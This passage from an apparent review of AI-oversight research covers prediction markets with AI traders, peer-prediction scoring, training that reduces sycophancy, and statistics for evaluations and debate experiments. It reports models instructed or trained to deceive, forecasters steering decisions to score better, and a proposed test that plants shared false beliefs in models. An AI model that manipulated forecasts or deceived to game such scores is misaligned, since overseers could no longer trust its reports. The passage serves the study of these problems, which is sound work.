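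Galanis ran part of this test on markets that pay out according to the true answer. Each market had three AI traders, each with a piece of private information, and the three pieces together determined the answer. In theory, rational traders bring the price to the correct value in every equilibrium, whatever the starting price. The experiment used starting prices of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and four levels of difficulty, and its first wave had 1,772 markets.

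At the two easiest levels, the median market gave the correct outcome a probability of almost 1. This fell to 0.73 at the third level and 0.5 at the hardest, where traders had to reason through several layers of what the others could infer from one another. The starting price had little effect on average but mattered at the hardest level. Traders thus failed to reach the equilibrium at the harder levels even though the true outcome determined their payouts. If a judge determined the payouts instead, the judge's errors would add to the traders' errors.

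Three months later, Galanis tested more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They did better at the three easier levels. They failed about as often as the earlier models at the hardest level, but more of their failures ended with a price near 0.5 and fewer with a confidently wrong one. This improvement matters to anyone relying on the price, but a single accuracy figure would not show it.

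Adding more traders may not help if they make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues ran markets on TruthfulQA using copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One copy alone was right 70.2% of the time, a market of ten 68.0% and a market of forty 69.6%. They measured how strongly two copies' errors were correlated and converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

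With $N = 10$ and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.70, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Mixing different model families reduced the correlation to about 0.40, which makes the ten equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

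Shared errors are a particular worry when one model plays both M and the adversary, as in the experiment by Gho and colleagues. If the model has a misconception, the adversary may have it too and so fail to correct it, and the price will then settle on the wrong answer.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A market can settle on the true outcome and still reward bad forecasts if people act on the price. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of one type have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves the risk at 90%, so both are far off. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which is fairly close to the resulting 90% risk but leaves patients without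 the care that would prevent most of their deaths.

The hospital could instead ask for forecasts of the outcome with and without extra care, and then choose. But it can score only the forecast for the option it chooses, and a forecaster can exploit this. Suppose action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25%. An honest forecaster leads the hospital to choose A and expects a logarithmic score of −0.69. If the forecaster instead claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the hospital chooses B and never scores the false forecast for A. B's outcome is easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56.

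Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Hudson solves this by using at least two forecasters and subtracting the average score of the others from each one's score. If both forecast B honestly, each scores −0.56 and the difference is zero, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision towards B.

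For each action, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast. If an honest forecaster says that A succeeds 50% of the time and a liar says 20%, the decision-maker still chooses A. The liar's expected score is then −0.92 against the honest forecaster's −0.69, a net loss of 0.22. A forecaster who exaggerates B's chance of success to 60% can get B chosen, but then loses to an honest rival by about 0.25.

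Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest, though the forecasts for the other actions may not be. The proof assumes that the forecasters all know the same true probabilities. If one of them knew less about some actions than about others, a rival could again gain by steering the decision towards those actions.

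Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let forecasts influence the decision during training. Models trained on an ordinary accuracy score became the most accurate about the chosen action, partly by steering the decision towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With the joint score, both accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept rising. Training with the joint score also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

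An experimenter who checked forecasts only against what happened would have preferred the manipulative models. A simulation gives the true probabilities for all eight actions, so the experimenter can also check the forecasts for actions that nobody took. The environment was a toy, and it is not known how the joint score would work on real decisions, where forecasters have different information.

Market making could have a similar problem if arguments are allowed to cite M's predictions, as they do in Hubinger's solution for sums. M's predictions would then influence the judge whose view M is supposed to predict. To detect this, an experimenter could show the predictions to some judges but not others, then compare both groups' verdicts with the answer key.

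### Traders who profit from a wrong price

A scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only for traders with no other interest in the price. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who pushes the price of a true claim from 0.5 to 0.2 loses 0.92. A trader who would gain 2 from a decision based on the lower price will accept that loss. In theory, manipulation can improve a market, because informed traders can profit by correcting the manipulated price.

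Laboratory evidence suggests that traders often fail to correct manipulated prices completely. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan ran 196 markets with student participants. Each market had eight traders, who between them had enough information to work out which of three states was true. Four managers watched the prices and voted for a policy. In some markets, two of the traders would earn a large bonus if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

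Without manipulators, the true state had the highest price in over 90% of markets. With manipulators, this fell to 75% when everyone knew they were present and 68% when the others knew only that there was a 50% chance they were present. The manipulators made prices less informative but did not reliably give the false state the highest price. They earned an average of 605 or 667 units, depending on what the others knew. They would have earned 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly.

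The managers then made poor use of the prices. Each gained 400 units from the right policy, lost 400 from a wrong one and received 100 for keeping the status quo. The prices were right 68% of the time, so always following them would have earned a manager 144 on average. In the manipulated markets, managers earned less than the 100 they would have got by ignoring the market. Suspicion alone also reduced earnings. When there were no manipulators but managers couldn't be sure of that, they missed 37% of the possible gain. An experiment on using markets to guide human overseers should therefore measure the overseers' decisions as well as the prices.

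Choo and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter in which manipulation made prices completely uninformative. Such results depend on how many manipulators there are, how much they can spend and how much they stand to gain, so an experimenter should vary all three.

Begin and colleagues tried similar experiments with language models, instructing some traders to work out the truth and bet against it. With nine of these hostile traders and one honest one, the market was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 44.0% for a group discussion with the same mix. With nine honest traders and one hostile one, the discussion was right more often, at 74.0% compared with 67.6% for the market.

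They also report that hostile traders can be deterred. When eight of them faced two honest traders, a rule that made them skip a bet whenever the true answer's price was above 0.65 raised accuracy from 55.2% to 77.2%. That is higher than the 68.0% for ten honest traders, which is suspicious. Applying the rule requires knowing which answer is true, so the answer key influenced the trades. The rule stopped hostile traders from betting when the market was already right, but let them bet when it was wrong. In those cases, a hostile trader who shared the honest traders' mistake would bet against the wrong answer and push the price towards the true one. A fair test would let the hostile traders see only the prices and decide when to bet.

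## Scoring answers against other answers when the truth is not known

The markets described so far need something outside the traders' reports to settle on, such as the true outcome or a judge's verdict. *Peer prediction* does not, because it scores an answer by how well it helps predict other participants' answers. If the participants have little in common except their knowledge of the truth, honest answers should predict one another better than invented ones.

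### Paying for agreement

The simplest version pays two people 1 each if their answers match and nothing if they differ:

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| **A says yes** | 1 each | 0 each |
| **A says no** | 0 each | 1 each |

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and each person independently has an 80% chance of believing the correct answer. If A believes "yes", the chance that B believes it too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If B is honest, A therefore scores 0.68 on average by saying "yes" and 0.32 by saying "no". The same is true for B, so honesty is an equilibrium.

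But if both people always say "yes", whatever they believe, each earns 1 and neither can gain by changing, so this is also an equilibrium. Both earn more than they would by answering honestly, but their answers contain no information.

When one answer is rare, honesty may not be an equilibrium. Suppose 10% of programs have a bug, and two reviewers each judge a program correctly 80% of the time. Most apparent bugs are false alarms, so a reviewer who sees one should expect the other to see it only 38% of the time, and scores higher on average by saying "no bug".

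A mechanism called Peer Truth Serum corrects this by dividing the payment for a match by how common the answer usually is. Honest reviewers would report bugs in 26% of programs, so a match on "bug" pays 1/0.26 (3.85) and a match on "no bug" pays 1/0.74 (1.35). A reviewer who sees a bug expects 1.48 for reporting it and 0.83 for reporting "no bug". However, if all reviewers always say "bug", they each earn 3.85 every time until the organisers revise their estimate of how common that answer is.

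Other mechanisms remove the advantage of always giving the same answer, but they need stronger assumptions:

| Mechanism | What it rewards | What "everyone says yes" earns | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | Matching a peer | More than honesty | Neither answer is too rare |
| Peer Truth Serum | Matching a peer, especially on a rare answer | Sometimes more than honesty | The public estimate of each answer's frequency fits participants' beliefs |
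| Mutual predictability | Making a peer's answer easier to predict | Less than honesty | Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related |
| Bayesian truth serum | Giving an answer that is more common than participants predicted | No more than honesty | Participants start with the same beliefs, and the group is large |

None of these four can distinguish an honest group from one where everyone reports the opposite of what they believe, because the answers predict one another equally well in both groups. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, say that ruling this out requires scoring each participant across several tasks. They rely instead on language models usually starting out close to honest.

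### Predicting one model's answer from another's

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used mutual predictability to evaluate and train language models. A small model, the *expert*, first sees how two participants answered some earlier questions. It then estimates how likely participant $t$ is to give its actual answer $A_t$ to a new question, once without seeing participant $s$'s answer and once after seeing it. Participant $s$ earns

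$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t),$$

added up over the other participants and all the experts. If seeing A's answer raises the probability of B's from 0.5 to 0.68, A earns 0.31. If everyone always says "yes", the expert can predict B's answer without help, so A earns nothing.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, if participants and experts all start with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. "Honesty" here means reporting the answer a participant privately reached, which may be wrong. The theorem covers only one participant deviating at a time, so it doesn't rule out collusion.

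A second theorem allows participants and experts to start with different beliefs, provided that the differences are bounded and the organisers draw many of both groups from the same population. For a question with four options, the formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, far more than the experiments used. This figure assumes that the bounds on variation add up to 1 and that a participant may gain up to 0.1 by lying.

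In the training experiment, the researchers damaged Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They had four copies of the original model answer questions from 85 subjects, with one copy told to deceive. The only expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each participant. The researchers then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Training with rewards from an ordinary judge restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

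Three of the four copies were honest, so an answer would usually have scored well just by resembling the majority. To check for this, Qiu and colleagues ran an evaluation with three honest and three deceptive models from different families. Peer prediction still favoured honest answers when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size.

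Qiu and colleagues explain that a weaker expert can work better because it cannot solve the question itself and has to rely on a participant's answer. Whether that answer is honest or deceptive therefore affects its predictions more than it would affect those of an expert that can solve the question. But results varied between pairings. A 360-million-parameter expert gave the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model the higher score on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter participants, the honest copy got the higher score on only 44%.

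A separate comparison measured how strongly scores correlated with whether answers were correct:

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Even a good score tends to correlate only weakly with a right-or-wrong result, but that doesn't explain the negative correlations. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers to choose one, so the method still needs known answers at that stage.

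### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Mytsyk and colleagues used the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. The answer $k$ then earns

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k},$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of respondents who gave it and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. Respondents also earn more for accurate predictions.

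In the two-answer example, people who believe "yes" expect 68% of the others to say it, and people who believe "no" expect only 32% to. If "yes" is correct, about 80% of a large group will say so, but the average prediction is only 58.5%. "Yes" therefore scores 0.31 and "no" scores −0.62. People treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so they expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts.

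The researchers used this score to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small language model, on true-or-false questions that each included a user's opinion. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses, each containing an answer and a prediction, and the reward came entirely from comparing these responses.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group of responses, following the user's opinion scores lower on average than answering honestly. For the proof, they treat the 64 responses as if they came from rational people with shared starting beliefs and separate private opinions. They don't prove that training will therefore reduce sycophancy.

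The user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of 100 test questions before training and on 4% after. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without it fell by two percentage points, which suggests that training mostly restored correct answers the model already had. Training with an answer key gave similar results. A simpler method that trained on labelled examples lowered the share of changed answers to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation.

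The effect was less consistent in the other four models the researchers tried. Only one became clearly less sycophantic on these questions, under one of two prompts. The researchers had used correct answers to choose which saved version of that model to test. They trained each model only once per setting.

A low rate of changed answers can be misleading. In one failed run, the researchers stopped rewarding accurate predictions, and the model began giving the same answer whether or not the user had expressed an opinion. It looked almost free of sycophancy under the training prompt, but its accuracy had dropped to about 50%.

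It is also unclear why the full method worked. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much, even though that reward doesn't depend on the answer. Peer Truth Serum also worked about as well, but Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which has stronger guarantees for small groups, did not. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that giving rarer answers a larger reward is what matters, but acknowledge that the unsuccessful mechanism's reward may simply have been noisier.

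### Mistakes that participants share

A false belief can make answers as predictable as a true one can. Mytsyk and colleagues say their reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. If all 64 responses give the same wrong answer and predict it with full confidence, each receives zero reward and training has no effect on the mistake.

The Bayesian truth serum can correct a mistaken majority if some participants are better informed. Suppose 35% know the right answer and also know that it is unpopular, so they predict that 30% will give it. The other 65% predict that only 10% will give it. The right answer then scores 0.87 and the popular wrong answer scores −0.24. This correction depends on an informed minority, which copies of one model may lack.

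The prediction markets of Begin and colleagues showed that using several models may not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Errors were even more closely related among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

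*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 exam-style problems and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. The models agreed on a wrong answer more often than chance would explain, though some answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Peer prediction may therefore become less able to detect the remaining mistakes as models improve.

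In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement across different models was the best way to choose among 12 solutions without an answer key, on every benchmark with room to improve. The paper attributes this to the models making different errors, and its formula for predicting accuracy includes a minimum error rate due to shared mistakes.

### Checking a random sample

Another approach is to have an evaluator check only some of the claims. Participants forecast the evaluator's conclusion about every claim without knowing which ones the evaluator will check, so they have reason to forecast each one carefully. If the evaluator checks one claim in ten and the organisers pay ten times as much for each checked forecast, the expected payment is the same as if the evaluator checked everything.

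An experiment in "amplifying generalist research" tried this with claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in books. She chose ten claims and spent three minutes estimating the accuracy of each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, and earned more the further they outperformed the group's combined forecast. She then spent six hours researching eight of the claims, selected at random.

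Nineteen forecasters, recruited mainly through a mailing list for people interested in forecasting, had an average combined score of −0.5. That is roughly the score for giving a 70% probability to something that turns out to be true. Van Nostrand's initial estimates scored about −4, similar to giving a true statement a probability of 5%. Online crowdworkers also scored about −4, but they didn't know who would evaluate the claims. The experiment showed that people could predict Van Nostrand's conclusions, but the successful forecasts cost about 20% more per question than asking her directly.

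Like a market settled on a judge's verdict, this target at best makes answers agree with Van Nostrand's, including any mistakes she makes. The organisers had no separate answer key and treated her conclusions as the truth when they calculated the value of the forecasts. She had also read the forecasters' sources and models, but not their opinions, before reaching her conclusions, so the forecasters could have influenced the result they were predicting.

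### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-resolving markets* don't need an evaluator. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability, and earlier forecasters earn more if their forecasts are close to the last one. Honest forecasting is an equilibrium, but the last forecaster may have the same misconception as everyone else.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade et al., 2026) proposes settling a market on evidence that traders submit. To decide which of two language models is better at a task, for example, traders could submit test questions with answers. The market closes after a set number of items and picks a winner at random, giving better odds to the model with more support. If one model gets 60% of the items right and the other 40%, the first might win 88% of the time, depending on a setting that the organisers choose. Traders then have little to gain by withholding evidence,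 because a few items hardly change the odds. Another language model checks the evidence, and traders can dispute its decisions. If traders submit wrong answers that the checking model accepts as correct, the market can favour the worse model.

### Using prices to decide what to check

Even an unreliable market could help an evaluator decide which outputs to check first. Scientists have tested this on published studies by having traders bet on whether the results would replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, 162 social scientists traded on 41 studies. Researchers then repeated the 12 studies with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. The results replicated for 83% of the high-priced studies and 33% of the low-priced ones.

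Traders may add little to information that is already available. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, final prices classified 69% of the repeated studies correctly. The starting prices, which the organisers calculated from the original studies' statistical results, classified 76% correctly.

No such results exist for an experiment that nobody has run before. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, had 39 participants trade on 22 hypotheses about how groups innovate. Neither the market nor a survey of the same people predicted the outcomes reliably. With 0.5 as the dividing line, the market was right about 11 of the 22. A forecast that every hypothesis would fail would have been right about 16.

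The ranking of the prices may have been slightly more useful than the prices themselves. Six of the seven hypotheses with the lowest prices failed, compared with 16 of all 22, though such a small difference could easily be chance. Two hypotheses priced at 0.81 and 0.74 also failed. Checking only low-priced hypotheses would have missed them, as it would miss any false claim that most traders believed. An evaluator who uses prices to choose what to check should therefore also check some high-priced claims at random.

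### Planting a shared false belief

An experimenter can test whether a peer score rewards shared mistakes by introducing a shared mistake on questions with known answers and keeping those answers out of the score. Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test, varying how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed with three. However, these participants were following instructions to deceive and each could invent a different falsehood, whereas models that have learned the same false fact would give more similar answers.

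A direct test would start with questions that every participant answers correctly. The experimenter would write a plausible false answer to each and train some participants on documents that present it as fact. Before scoring anything, the experimenter should confirm that these participants give the false answer when they have nothing to gain from it. The experimenter should then vary the number of participants who hold the false belief from one to all, and do separate runs in which the expert holds it too.

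In each run, the experimenter would assign one participant the correct answer and then the false one, and compare the two scores while leaving the other participants' answers unchanged. In a control group, each participant should learn a different false answer. If the score penalises these differing false answers but rewards the shared one, it measures agreement, not truth. The experimenter should also train the participants on the score to see whether those who still know the correct answer abandon it.

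If the correct answer still scores higher when three of four participants hold the false belief, the mechanism does more than count votes. If the false answer scores higher once two of them hold it, a developer would need to know how often half of the participants make the same mistake on the questions that matter.

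## Sample sizes, comparisons and other statistical choices

An experimenter who tests 300 independent questions and finds no false pass can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the false-pass rate is at most about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a test of that size would still find no false pass about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

After $n$ clean results, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or about $3/n$. Thirty clean results give a bound of about 10%, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

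Clean results are even weaker evidence that a change to a system has made failures rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how likely a clean result is at two failure rates. With 520 tests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is almost no evidence for the lower rate there.

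*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes models for which 2,000 samples typically contain no failure, either before or after training meant to make failures rarer. Both failure rates are then probably below 0.15%, but one could still be many times the other. The paper proposes making failures more common by reversing the change training made to the model's output probabilities, then estimating the original rates from the failures that appear. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the altered model predicts the original's behaviour.

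### Searches that miss false passes or raise false alarms

The 1% bound assumes that the experimenter would notice every false pass. Suppose the search finds only 20% of the false passes planted in a trial. If it then finds none in 300 questions, the rate of detectable false passes is at most 1%, so the full rate could be as high as 5%.

The 20% detection rate is also an estimate. If the search caught 8 of 40 planted false passes, the true rate could be as low as about 10%, which would raise the bound to about 10%. Real false passes may be harder to find than planted ones.

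A search can err in the other direction by flagging correct outputs. If it flags a share $q$ of all outputs, catches a share $h$ of the wrong ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the correct ones, the true share of wrong outputs is

$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{h - f}.$$

If a model used to detect wrong outputs flags 5% of all outputs, catches 80% of wrong ones and flags 3% of correct ones, then 2.6% of outputs are wrong. If it instead flags 4% of correct ones, the estimate drops to 1.3%. An experimenter who measured the false-alarm rate on 300 hand-checked correct outputs would know it only to within about two percentage points, which is too imprecise to support either figure.

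*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates failure rates by combining a small set of outputs labelled by experts with a much larger set labelled only by a model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two kinds of data to test whether the failure rate exceeds a chosen limit. It adjusts the passing threshold for the labelling model's measured errors, to limit the risk of certifying an unreliable model.

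### Other questions and stronger optimisers

These bounds apply only to questions like those in the sample. If 30 of the 300 questions were geometry problems, the false-pass rate on geometry could still be up to about 10%, even with no false passes in the sample. The result sets no limit for kinds of question the sample left out, however many other questions the experimenter tested.

The bounds don't apply to a stronger optimiser either, because it finds rarer false passes. If one output in 100,000 is a false pass that outscores every correct answer, a test of 300 questions with best-of-64 has an 83% chance of producing no false passes. With best-of-10,000, the selected answer will be a false pass on 9.5% of questions.

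Kaur makes a similar point about safety tests. A measured failure rate depends on the model, the method of searching for failures, the scoring rule and the sampling method. Using more questions reduces the uncertainty only for that combination.

### Several answers to the same question

Drawing several answers to each question gives more data, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If an experimenter draws $m$ answers to each of $k$ questions, and two answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent answers is

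$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 questions, eight answers each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 800 answers are equivalent to about 178 independent ones. Drawing more answers per question would never raise this above 200, while adding another 100 questions with eight answers each would raise it to 356. If the model always answers a question the same way, the correlation is 1 and the 800 answers are equivalent to only 100. If none of the answers is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is then 3%, not the 0.4% obtained by mistakenly using $n = 800$.

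Different questions can be correlated too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The *standard error* measures how much a result would typically vary across repeats of the test with new questions. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while allowing for shared passages gave 1.34. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Debate experiments that ask several questions about one hidden story need the same correction.

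To make it, the experimenter first adds up the deviations from the average within each group and only then squares them:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar s$ is the average score, $c$ runs over the groups and $n$ is the total number of questions. If the answers to a group's questions are all wrong, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

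Setting the model to always give its most likely answer removes the variation between answers to one question, but Miller advises against it. If the probability of a correct answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions, this setting makes every question score either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. The setting also changes the system under test, which matters to a developer who plans to use best-of-n and so needs the model's answers to vary.

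A statistical model can also estimate the different sources of variation directly. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use such models, which also estimate how hard each question is, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. Many researchers publish results without such an adjustment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical tests of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the true standard error is twice the reported one.

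### Pooled runs and selected peaks

Correlated answers are one of several problems in Kenton and colleagues' comparison of debate training with training by a judge alone. Their three single-player runs differed only in their random seeds, while three of their four debate runs had different word limits for the critic and the fourth had a different prompt.

For each run, the researchers used the answer key to find the point in training where accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over neighbouring measurements, was highest. They then pooled the answers from around these peaks. Treating every answer as independent, they calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak accuracy of 74.7% was truly higher than the single-player peak of 72.6%.

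As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the 99.87% figure is overconfident, and a proper correction would first combine the answers to each problem. For example, if each problem had eight answers with a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty would be about 2.1 times as large and the figure would fall to about 92%. Comparing the two methods problem by problem could recover some of the lost precision, because both methods would face the same hard problems.

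The calculation also leaves out luck in training, which affects every answer from a run. If debate made no difference, the four debate runs would have the four highest peaks of the seven by chance one time in 35. A test based on ranking the runs therefore couldn't give a probability below about 3%, however many problems each model answered. Kenton and colleagues report that the debate runs varied about as much as the single-player runs and had similar peaks. This makes pooling them more reasonable, but the comparison still has only seven runs.

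Picking the highest point also biases the result upward. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 73%, and an experimenter tests each one on a new set of 500 problems. The best of the 20 results will be nearly 77% on average, purely by luck. Kenton and colleagues measured peak accuracy with the same answers they had used to find the peak. This raises the figure for both methods, but it may raise debate's more, because accuracy in the debate runs stayed near its peak for longer, which gave more chances for a lucky measurement.

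An experimenter can avoid this bias by using half of the held-out problems to choose the checkpoint and the other half to measure its accuracy. The later decline in the single-player runs is more convincing than the two-point difference between peaks, because it is a trend over many checkpoints and does not depend on choosing the best one.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The *power* of an experiment is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. To detect the difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, each condition needs about

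$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent questions. For accuracies of 75% and 73%, this is about 7,500 questions per condition. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number.

Using the same questions in both conditions can greatly reduce this number, because questions answered correctly in both, or incorrectly in both, no longer add noise to the difference. Suppose 6% of questions are answered correctly only in the first condition and 4% only in the second. About 2,000 questions are then enough to detect the two-point difference. If the figures are 11% and 9%, detecting the same difference takes about 3,900 questions.

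Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. In his example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, assuming that the experimenter pairs the questions and that a model's score on each question doesn't vary by chance. When scores do vary, the experimenter can detect smaller differences by drawing more answers per question. With 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

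Small experiments can reveal large effects. Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* repeated part of Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiment with 40 questions. It used GPT-4 Turbo for every role and did not select arguments for persuasiveness.

| Condition | Correct verdicts out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 16 |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 13 |
| Consultant arguing for the right answer | 39 |
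| Debate | 33 |
| Debate in which the judge can ask questions | 30 |
| Judge with the full story | 34 |

The 95% interval for debate runs from about 67% to 93%. The gain over the judge alone is too large to be due to chance. The scores for the two kinds of debate differ by only three questions, which could easily be due to chance, so this difference cannot support Fleming's suggestion that letting the judge ask questions helps only when the debaters are more highly optimised.

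Fleming gives an average of 57.5% for the two consultancy conditions, but the counts in the table give 52 out of 80, or 65%. Debate's advantage over consultancy is therefore 17.5 points, not 25. If the conditions are treated as independent, the interval for this advantage runs from about 3 to 32 points.

### Many tests and few models

There is no simple formula for the uncertainty of a difference in macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a *paired bootstrap* to compare debate with consultancy:

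1. From the 976 programming problems, draw 976 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate macro-F1 for debate and for consultancy on this same draw, and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences gives the interval.

One pair of Qwen models gained 14.0 points from debate, with an interval of 10.5 to 17.8. The pair of Opus models gained slightly more, 15.7 points, but was tested on only 120 puzzles, so its interval was much wider, from 6.2 to 25.8.

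Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. Elasky and colleagues report about 30 comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level.

The *Holm correction* limits this risk. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest (a p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference). With five tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on. The experimenter treats the first p-value that is not below its limit, and all larger ones, as not significant.

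| Debater and judge | p-value | Limit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | below 0.001 | 0.010 | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | below 0.001 | 0.0125 | yes |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.003 | 0.0167 | yes |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.234 | 0.025 | no |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.930 | 0.050 | no |

The three gains remain significant after correction for these five tests. Elasky and colleagues did not correct across all 30 comparisons, which they describe as separate exploratory groups, and the Opus result might not remain significant under that stricter correction.

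These intervals estimate only what would happen if the same models faced new problems. The experiment's evidence about other models comes from a sample of five judge-debater pairs, which are not fully independent because Qwen3.5-35B is the judge in one pair and the debater in another.

With so few pairs, researchers can easily find a characteristic that seems to explain which pairs benefit. A measurement unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three pairs that gained above the two that didn't. If researchers tried four unrelated measurements, at least one would do so about a third of the time.

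Changing one thing within a pair gives better evidence about the cause. Elasky and colleagues kept the finished transcripts from the larger Qwen pair and replaced only the judge, with a stronger model. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 for consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 for debate, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. This fits their explanation that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, but the result comes from only one pair.

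### When a test finds no difference

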